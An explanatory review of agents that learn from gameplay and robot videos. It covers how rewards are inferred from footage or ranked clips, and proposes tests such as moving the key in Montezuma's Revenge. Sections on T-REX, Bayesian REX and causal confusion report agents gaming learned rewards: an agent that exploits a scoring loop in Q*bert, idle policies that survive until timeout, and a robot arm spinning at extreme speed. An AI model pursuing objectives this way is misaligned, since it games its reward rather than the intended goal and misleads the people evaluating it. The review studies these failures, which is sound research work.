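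The paper reports five training runs per task in its general description of the experiments, but three in the captions of the Atari curves and the overall comparison. Three is the safer number for these results because the captions describe the plotted data directly. The paper also reports five runs for a separate test of how well the inverse models transferred to new robot goals. Three runs per game are enough to detect large differences, such as the one between Mirror and BCO, but not to rank methods with similar scores.

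The comparison with VIPER is the least reliable because Ryu and colleagues did not run VIPER on Atari. They read its scores off the published curve for the first million decisions and converted them into percentages of the expert's score. Stopping at a million decisions may explain why VIPER does poorly here but approached its expert in its own paper, and it may catch up with more training. The two experiments also used different experts and learning algorithms.

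### What the learned planner could and couldn't predict

The difference between the two versions of Mirror suggests that the planner is the weak part on Atari. Ryu and colleagues think it most likely lacked the computing power to predict fine details such as the motion of small projectiles. This is plausible because the planner compresses each 84-by-84-pixel frame from 7,056 grey values to 98 numbers, and a shot only a pixel or two wide can easily be lost.

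The planner also generates eight versions of every predicted frame in this compressed form and averages them. If a shot could appear in either of two places, the average may show it in neither. An inverse dynamics model may then wrongly infer that FIRE was not pressed. VIPER has a similar weakness, since Escontrela and colleagues report that a grid with too few codes can omit the ball in Breakout.

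Ryu and colleagues found it essential to train the learned planner on recoveries from mistakes as well as ordinary expert play, an advantage that a viewer of YouTube videos wouldn't have. They began with 200,000 steps of expert play and then let an early version of Mirror control the game. At each step, there was a 10% chance that the expert would take over in a branch of the game and play 20 steps from the agent's position. They then trained the planner on the enlarged collection and repeated the process. In later rounds, they disturbed the agent's actions to produce more kinds of mistakes.

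This procedure, called DAgger (dataset aggregation), requires an expert who can play from any position on request. The planner's training set grew to several times the million decisions allowed to the agent, so that limit doesn't include all the data the method needs.

Comparing Mirror with Grounding, a method by Luo and Du, helps separate the effect of this extra footage from that of Mirror's design. Grounding trains an agent to reach a picture several steps ahead and lets it choose how to get there. On Atari, Grounding's planner used the same expert play and recoveries as Mirror's, yet Grounding scored far lower. The extra footage alone therefore can't explain Mirror's lead over Grounding, but it could explain much of the lead over BCO and LAIfO, which had no recoveries to learn from.

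None of these comparisons includes Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!. VIPER and Mirror learned from programs that had mastered their games by using the score, so the tests covered only games that an agent can learn without watching anyone. Even Rainbow, DQN's stronger successor, scored little or nothing in those two games, so another program or a person would have to supply the footage. A person could not easily provide millions of steps of play or take over thousands of times from positions the agent had reached.

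There is some indirect evidence that a video reward can help when the environment reward is rare. On six simulated robot tasks that give a reward only after a long series of correct actions, VIPER did better than an agent trained on the task's own reward. VIPER's demonstrations came from a planning program that had full information about the scene and didn't need to discover the reward by trial and error.

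Ryu and colleagues tested longer sequences of goals in Minecraft, where human recordings already contain many mistakes and recoveries. They adapted a general video model to about 2,900 hours of contractors' play, and Mirror learned the controls itself. In tasks without a score, it found a cave in 82% of attempts, compared with 95% for people, and made a waterfall in 36%, but it never completed an animal pen or a village house. VIPER failed at all four. In survival mode, a hand-written program used the agent's inventory to select the next item for the planner. After 140 hours of play, Mirror made a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of episodes and an iron one in 15.6%, but never found a diamond. When compared under the same episode rules after the same amount of play, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of episodes and DreamerV3, which learned from rewards, made one in 1.7%. When an inverse dynamics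 model trained on recorded human actions carried out the plans, the agent found a diamond in 5.5% of episodes. With an oracle planner, Mirror found diamonds after about 80 hours without any recorded actions. Ryu and colleagues conclude that the planner is the main bottleneck here too, since it had only a few hours of footage for each of the later stages and often failed to show a way out of situations that human players rarely enter.

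## Does the agent learn the goal of the game or only the demonstrator's route?

Mirror, VIPER and the YouTube agent all played the games in their footage, so their scores can't show whether they pursued the player's goal or only followed a good player's route. Testing them on an altered game could show this, for example by moving the key in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

### Four rewards that fit one video

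Suppose a video shows the explorer taking the key, unlocking a door and going on to the last room without wasting a step. This play could be optimal under any of these rewards:

- points, because the key and the treasures on the way raise the score
- reaching the last room, because the explorer needs the key to get through the door
- retracing this particular path
- zero everywhere, because every way of playing is then equally good

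Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward from demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a reward that is always zero makes any set of demonstrations look optimal, so the method needs a further assumption. Burnwal and colleagues explain that one common choice is to pick the most random policy that still explains the demonstrations. This determines the policy, but many rewards can still explain that policy.

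Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, calculated how much of a reward stays undetermined even with unlimited data. Let R₁ be the player's true reward. Another reward R₂ has the same optimal actions if some function Ψ gives every situation s a number such that, for every action a,

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

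with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here s′ is the next situation and E averages over the possible next situations. Ψ(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent can collect under R₂ from s onwards.

For example, suppose a corridor has three positions, 0, 1 and 2, and γ = 0.9. The player always steps right, and the episode ends at position 2, where the key is. A key reward gives 1 for reaching position 2 and 0 otherwise, so Ψ is 0.9 at position 0 and 1 at position 1. A route reward gives 0 for a step to the right and −1 for anything else, so Ψ is 0 everywhere.

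| Position and move | Key reward: left side | Key reward: Ψ(s) | Route reward: left side | Route reward: Ψ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, step right | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, stand still | 0.81 | 0.90 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, step right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, stand still | 0.90 | 1.00 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, step left | 0.81 | 1.00 | −1 | 0 |

Under both rewards, only stepping right makes the two sides equal, so even an unlimited number of videos of this player in this corridor could not show which reward the player had.

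The theorem assumes a player who takes every optimal action at least some of the time. If the reward were zero everywhere, such a player would sometimes stand still or turn back, so always stepping right rules that reward out. But a single video can't justify the assumption, because a player indifferent to the outcome might still happen to walk to the key.

Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source. A silent video is a full log of play with the button presses and rewards deleted, so it leaves at least as much ambiguity about the goal as the full log does.

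Skalse and colleagues prove that if a player makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, according to a known formula, the player's behaviour narrows down the possible rewards much further than perfect play would. The remaining candidates differ only in two ways. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ and never changes which policies are optimal. The other shifts reward between possible next situations without changing the average. To learn more about the goal from a flawed player, researchers would have to know the formula, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely fit such models exactly.

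This ambiguity doesn't matter if the agent plays the unchanged game and finds an optimal policy, because every reward that satisfies the condition leads to the same optimal play.

### Moving the key

Ambiguity about the reward matters when the game changes. In the original room, the explorer only ever picks up a key from one platform. A reward for picking one up from another platform could be large, zero or negative without affecting how anyone should play the original game, so footage of that game can't determine that reward.

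Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action has different consequences in the new game, a reward that fits the old game perfectly can have any average value for that action there. The result assumes that the reward can depend on the situation the action leads to, as a reward for obtaining a key would.

If an agent played optimally in an altered room, its behaviour would reveal something about its reward:

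| Reward | Key on another platform | Explorer starts with a key |
|---|---|---|
| Points | Fetches the key from its new place | Still fetches the other key if it earns points |
| Reaching the last room | Fetches the key from its new place | Goes straight to the door |
| Retracing the path | Goes to the old platform | Goes to the old platform |
| Zero everywhere | Does anything | Does anything |

Moving the key would distinguish an agent that learned the demonstrator's route from one that learned a goal requiring the key, but it wouldn't distinguish an agent that seeks points from one that seeks progress through the rooms. Giving the explorer a key at the start could distinguish those two.

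Researchers could run this test with a trained policy that no longer learns, or they could keep the reward and retrain the agent in the altered room. A fixed policy can fail even if it was trained with the right reward, a problem known as goal misgeneralization. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the platform game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training, so agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Retraining removes that problem, so it tests the reward itself.

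If the YouTube agent retrained in the altered room with its old checkpoints and no game score, it would still earn rewards for walking to the old platform. Later checkpoints show the key in the inventory. If the embedding responds only weakly to the inventory, the agent could continue along the old route without the key until it reached the locked door. If the response is strong, the rewards would stop at the old platform. The agent would then have to find the key elsewhere and return to the route without any reward, and the checkpoints were supposed to make that kind of exploration unnecessary.

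The results for VIPER and Mirror would depend on how their video models handled a room missing from the training footage. With Mirror's oracle planner, the result would depend on whether the expert could find the moved key.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an agent trained on video learns the goal of the game or only the demonstrator's route. Aytar and colleagues varied the start of their test games only by adding 1 to 30 do-nothing steps, which change the timing but not the positions of the explorer and the key.

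Software for some related tests already exists. *HackAtari* (2024) describes modified Atari games, and its options for Montezuma's Revenge include starting the agent at a random position in the room, giving it a full inventory and assigning items to rooms at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) lists the same three options. None of them moves the key within the first room, but assigning items at random would show whether an agent still makes the usual trip when a different item is on the platform.

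Starting the agent from a random position would also be a useful test. An agent that recognises the route could walk to its nearest point and continue, while one that has memorised how to leave the usual starting position might fail immediately. But failure wouldn't prove that the agent had the wrong goal. Salimans and Chen trained their agent on the game score, from starting points all along a demonstration, and still found that its policy did not generalise as well as a human player.

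### What the 2018 results support

Aytar and colleagues describe their work as closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, because it can be seen as learning a reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour. But their method is designed to reward the agent for reaching points along the demonstrator's route, and it never estimates why the demonstrator went that way.

In one recording, though, the agent improved the timing of its jumps over enemies while still following the expert's path, so it wasn't replaying button presses. Neither was Mirror when it omitted the expert's useless presses of FIRE. But the better timing doesn't show that the agent had a goal beyond the route. An explorer who dies collects fewer checkpoints, so better timing also increases the imitation reward.

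The scores from the imitation reward alone show how much an agent can achieve by following the demonstrator's route. In Private Eye, where nearly all the points lie on that route, the agent scored 98,212.5, more than 96% of the demonstrator's total. All four videos ended with between 101,500 and 101,800 points, so it doesn't matter much which one supplied the checkpoints.

Adding the environment reward raised the scores, but two versions of the paper disagree about how much:

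| | Lower set of scores | Gain | Higher set of scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 35,926 to 41,098 | 5,172 | 37,233 to 58,175 | 20,942 |
| Pitfall! | 53,408 to 60,259 | 6,851 | 54,912 to 76,813 | 21,900 |
| Private Eye | 98,213 to 98,763 | 551 | 98,213 to 98,763 | 551 |

The gains in the first two games suggest that the agent left points uncollected when it was rewarded only for following the route. If it had already inferred from the video that points were the goal, adding the score to its reward should have made less difference. This isn't conclusive, because the extra reward could also have helped the agent get further along the same route, and each score comes from a single best policy. The small gain in Private Eye doesn't help decide between these explanations, because the agent was already within 3,600 points of the best video.

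These gains also aren't evidence that the agent learned a goal by watching, because the version that collected more points received a reward directly from the emulator.

Brown and colleagues state that the YouTube method relies on high-scoring demonstrations and can't outperform them. The scores in Private Eye fit this claim. In the other two games, checking it requires knowing which player the agent followed. For example, the agent's higher score in Montezuma's Revenge, 58,175, is above three of the five listed videos and below the other two.

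### Learning a reward from ranked videos

To infer a goal, an agent needs information that fits some possible reward functions better than others. Brown and colleagues got this information by ranking the videos from worst to best. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), needs no record of the demonstrator's actions.

T-REX trains a network r̂ to assign a reward to each observation, which is a stack of four frames. For a clip from a worse video and a clip from a better one, let J_worse and J_better be the sums of these rewards. The loss is

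L = −log [exp(J_better) / (exp(J_worse) + exp(J_better))]

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct ranking. Suppose each clip has three observations. The network gives the worse clip rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, totaling 0.6, and the better clip rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, totaling 1.1. The probability of the correct ranking is then 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. If training raises the better clip's total to 2.6, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

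An all-zero reward would give both clips a total of 0, so each would have a 0.5 probability of being ranked higher and the loss would be 0.69. The network can always improve on this if the ranking is consistent. A reward for retracing one path would also do badly if it didn't give the better of two failed attempts a higher total.

The ranking also lets the agent outperform the demonstrator. If the videos show players breaking 5, 10 and 15 bricks in Breakout, a reward for each broken brick fits this ranking. The total reward is highest when all the bricks are broken, so the agent can learn to break more than the 15 it would reach by imitating the best player.

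Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games. For each game, they recorded 12 full episodes from PPO agents at different stages of training and ranked them by score. For every game except Enduro, they drew 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long. The clip from the better episode never started earlier than the one from the worse episode, which encourages the network to assign higher rewards as the game progresses. They hid the score and the number of lives so the network couldn't use them. They then trained a new PPO agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

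| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, all except Hero, while BCO scored below the average demonstration in all eight. The T-REX scores are the best of three training runs, so they reflect what the method can achieve more than what it usually achieves. The demonstrations were also weak, which left a lot of room to improve on them.

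Some of the learned rewards seem to reflect the goal of the game. In Space Invaders, the frame with the highest predicted reward shows every alien destroyed, which never happened in the demonstrations. In Breakout, the corresponding frame shows most of the bricks gone and the ball about to hit another brick.

An agent can also score highly with a poor understanding of the game. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly when play differed from the demonstrations, yet this game had the largest improvement. The agent had found that it could repeatedly score points by luring an enemy over the edge, which no demonstration showed. In Pong, the network learned to favour long games without a clear winner, and the agent lost by two points on average.

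### What the ranking contributes

Ranking videos by score gives the agent information about the score, even if nobody tells it how many points each video earned. To find out whether ordinary viewers could supply the ranking, Brown and colleagues showed online workers pairs of the same recordings and asked which player did better. They collected six answers for each pair and used the most common answer.

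The workers agreed with the true ranking on between 58.6% and 88.1% of the usable pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It scored almost nothing in Enduro, where the workers were least accurate. The workers also received a short description of each game's goal, so part of what the agent learned came from that description, not just the videos.

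On simulated robot tasks, the researchers avoided the need for human rankings by assuming that a learner's later attempts were better than its earlier ones. On most tasks, this produced results similar to those from the true ranking. A person who uploads years of attempts at the same game might provide a comparable series, but the researchers didn't test this with Atari footage.

Play by human novices was a harder test. Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings for each of five games and ranked them by score.

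| Game | Best novice | Average novice | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275.0 | 0.0 |
| Ms. Pacman | 1,360 | 818.3 | 550.7 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 439.6 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290.0 | 1,092.0 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864.3 | 20,000.2 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, a T-REX agent trained on twelve ranked recordings scored zero, while an earlier agent rewarded for following the route in one expert video scored tens of thousands of points. Brown and colleagues suggest that T-REX struggles when the player must navigate a maze and balance several objectives, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. This could also explain T-REX's failure in Hero.

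The agent may have scored zero because the network learned the wrong reward, or because it learned a useful one that the agent couldn't reach by exploring. The comparison with the YouTube agent is also uneven, because that agent followed an expert. An experiment that combined ranked expert and novice videos with checkpoints from the best video could separate the reward problem from the exploration problem.

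Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between all possible clips, with a known pattern of errors, would determine the reward for everything that can happen in the game. But the key can't appear on a different platform in the original game, so even these comparisons wouldn't determine what picking it up there is worth. The researchers suggest combining data from several environments. For Montezuma's Revenge, that would mean using footage with the key in different places.

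### Rewards that favour doing nothing

Ranked videos often differ in several ways at once. In the space shooter Beam Rider, a player who scores more usually also survives longer, so a reward for each moment survived can explain much of the ranking that a reward for shooting enemies would explain.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) measured this problem with Bayesian REX in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. The method samples many reward functions in proportion to their probability given the rankings, instead of learning a single one. Each has the form R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a fixed 64-number embedding of the screen and w is a list of weights. Because only w changes, the method can draw 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop.

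Bayesian REX trains its embedding partly on the temporal distance task that Aytar and colleagues introduced. It also trains the embedding to predict actions and their effects, so it uses recorded actions, which T-REX doesn't need.

The researchers used the sampled rewards to evaluate several policies, including one that never pressed a button. For each policy, they calculated the average predicted total and the 5th percentile, meaning the total that only 5% of the sampled rewards gave a result below. "Partly trained" in this table means the best of four policies that had trained for a while on the real score.

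| Game and policy | Average prediction | 5th percentile | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |
| Breakout, partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1,021 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 | 8,780 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 7,000 |

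Doing nothing in Beam Rider received a higher average prediction than the partly trained policy, although it scored no points. Its prediction per step was only about a nineteenth as high, but its games lasted 34 times as long because they continued until the emulator timed out. In Breakout, the player can also avoid losing by never releasing the ball.

The 5th percentile of total reward revealed the problem with the idle policy in Beam Rider, because some plausible reward functions gave that policy an extremely low total. The same measure was misleading in Breakout, where it made the best policy look riskier than doing nothing. None of the Breakout demonstrations had scored more than 32 points, so their rankings couldn't rule out that the player was supposed to hit only the lower bricks.

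The researchers then added two more recordings, ranking an episode from the 401-point policy above all the demonstrations and an idle episode below them. The average prediction for doing nothing fell to −5.0, while the prediction for the 401-point policy rose to 606.8 and its 5th percentile to 289.1. The two recordings fixed this mistake, but someone had to notice it and know which policy was better.

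Brown and colleagues wrote the idle policies themselves, so these results show that the rewards could be exploited, but not that a learning agent would find the exploit. PPO trained on the most probable reward beat the best demonstration in all five games tested, scoring 5,870.3 in Beam Rider and 393.1 in Breakout.

Survival time doesn't fully explain the learned rewards either. The researchers compared four human demonstrations of Beam Rider, each exactly 1,000 steps long. The player played well in the first, played badly in the second, sought out enemy bullets in the third, and pretended to play in the fourth by moving and shooting while trying to miss. The average predictions were 12.4, 10.7, 6.6 and 8.4, which matched the order of the true scores of 1,092, 396, 0 and 176. The learned reward therefore rated pretend play below both good and bad play.

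### High accuracy with the wrong reward

A learned reward can also fail when it is trained on much more data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used 52,326 ranked pairs of recordings for each of three simulated robot tasks. T-REX's 12 recordings provide only 66 such pairs before the program cuts the recordings into clips.

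| Task | Correct rankings on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agents failed even though they were good at maximising the learned rewards. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failed policy 45.0 and a policy trained on the true reward 3.4. The failed policy spun the arm quickly because fast movement was weakly correlated with success in the training data, and it reached speeds far beyond any in the recordings.

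The feeding task is the closest comparison to moving the key in Montezuma's Revenge. Most recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the person's face. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of getting closer to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. In Montezuma's Revenge, every recording from the unaltered first room shows the key in the same place, by the same platform. Either being on that platform or having the key would explain why successful attempts ranked higher.

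When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant measurements from the network's input, performance improved greatly in the reaching task. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading measurement was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the network needed. When the network had no information about the food, the learned reward led to success in only 4.0% of feeding attempts, compared with 97.3% when it had everything it needed. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An embedding that ignored the inventory in Montezuma's Revenge could cause a similar error by rewarding the agent for reaching the door without the key.

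These experiments show that correctly ranking new videos is weak evidence that a reward network has found the goal if the new videos resemble the ones it was trained on. In some experiments, a network with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. The experiments don't show how often T-REX gets the goal wrong on Atari. The robot tasks used lists of measurements instead of pictures, and T-REX's Atari agents usually played better than their demonstrators.

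Tien and colleagues suggest collecting more rankings as the agent learns, similar to the fix that worked in Breakout. Their experiment with the scratching task points to a different fix. More data and a larger network didn't help, but performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had successfully scratched.

*Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) applies a similar idea to the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Its agents recognise objects by colour and build explicit rules about them, for example that reaching the key makes the door usable and that touching the skull causes failure. They receive a demonstration, as well as a signal when the explorer leaves the room or loses a life. After 25 million actions, they succeeded in about 90% of attempts, with one life per attempt.

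A rule about reaching the key should still apply if the key is on another platform, since the agent tracks each object's position. But the researcher chose the types of object and event in advance. The success signal also supplied the goal, so the agents had to work out how to leave the room but did not have to infer that the demonstrator wanted to leave.

### Recent tests of goal inference from video

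Psychologists use a version of the moved-key test with infants. An actor repeatedly reaches for one of two objects, the objects swap places, and the psychologists test whether the infant expects the actor to go to the same object or the same location. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) adapted this test for machines. In one version, the agent takes the same time to reach its target in the expected and unexpected outcomes, so a program can't use duration to tell the outcomes apart.

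*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) describes a similar test with 200 adults, each of whom watched one video. In half of the videos, a living actor, such as a girl or a dog, moved to one of two objects. The objects then swapped places behind a grey screen, and the viewer chose the more likely continuation. The other videos used a non-living object as the actor, so the test can check whether people expect only living things to have goals. An Atari version could swap the key with another item and test which continuation a video model rates as more likely, without the agent having to play.

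Several videos of the same behaviour can rule out explanations that fit only one of them. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) includes a survey in which people explain a behaviour first from one clip and then from three. In its example, someone moves a blue box out of a corner and puts a red circle there. The person might want the red circle in the corner, or might want to move everything except blue boxes there. A second clip could help to decide between these only if it differed from the first, for example by including a green object. Most gameplay videos don't vary in this way. Every player of Montezuma's Revenge, for example, starts in the same room with the same key.

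Other tests provide a list of possible goals. *EgoToM* (2025) uses videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view and asks multiple-choice questions about the wearer's goal. A language model writes three wrong goals for each question and has to make them plausible. A model that answers correctly may be relying on general knowledge, for example that people often pick up scissors and thread to sew. That knowledge helps less in a game with unfamiliar rules.

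*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) measures how much better models infer an agent's goal as they observe more of its path. The best of four models identified the correct goal in 13.9% of cases after a tenth of the path, 36.3% after half and 55.6% after all of it. Its results were similar for agents that hadn't appeared in training.

*Entangle* (2026) describes a robot system that infers what to do from videos of people and then does it. One task has deliberately strange goals, in which the robot tips a block out of a dustpan, puts a pen in the dustpan and balances a brush on the pen holder. A robot that relied on the usual purpose of a dustpan would fail, so success requires using the video. But the objects move only slightly between trials, so a robot could do well by copying the demonstrated movements with small corrections. Swapping the positions of the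 dustpan and the pen holder would test whether the robot had learned what to do with the objects or only where to move its arms.
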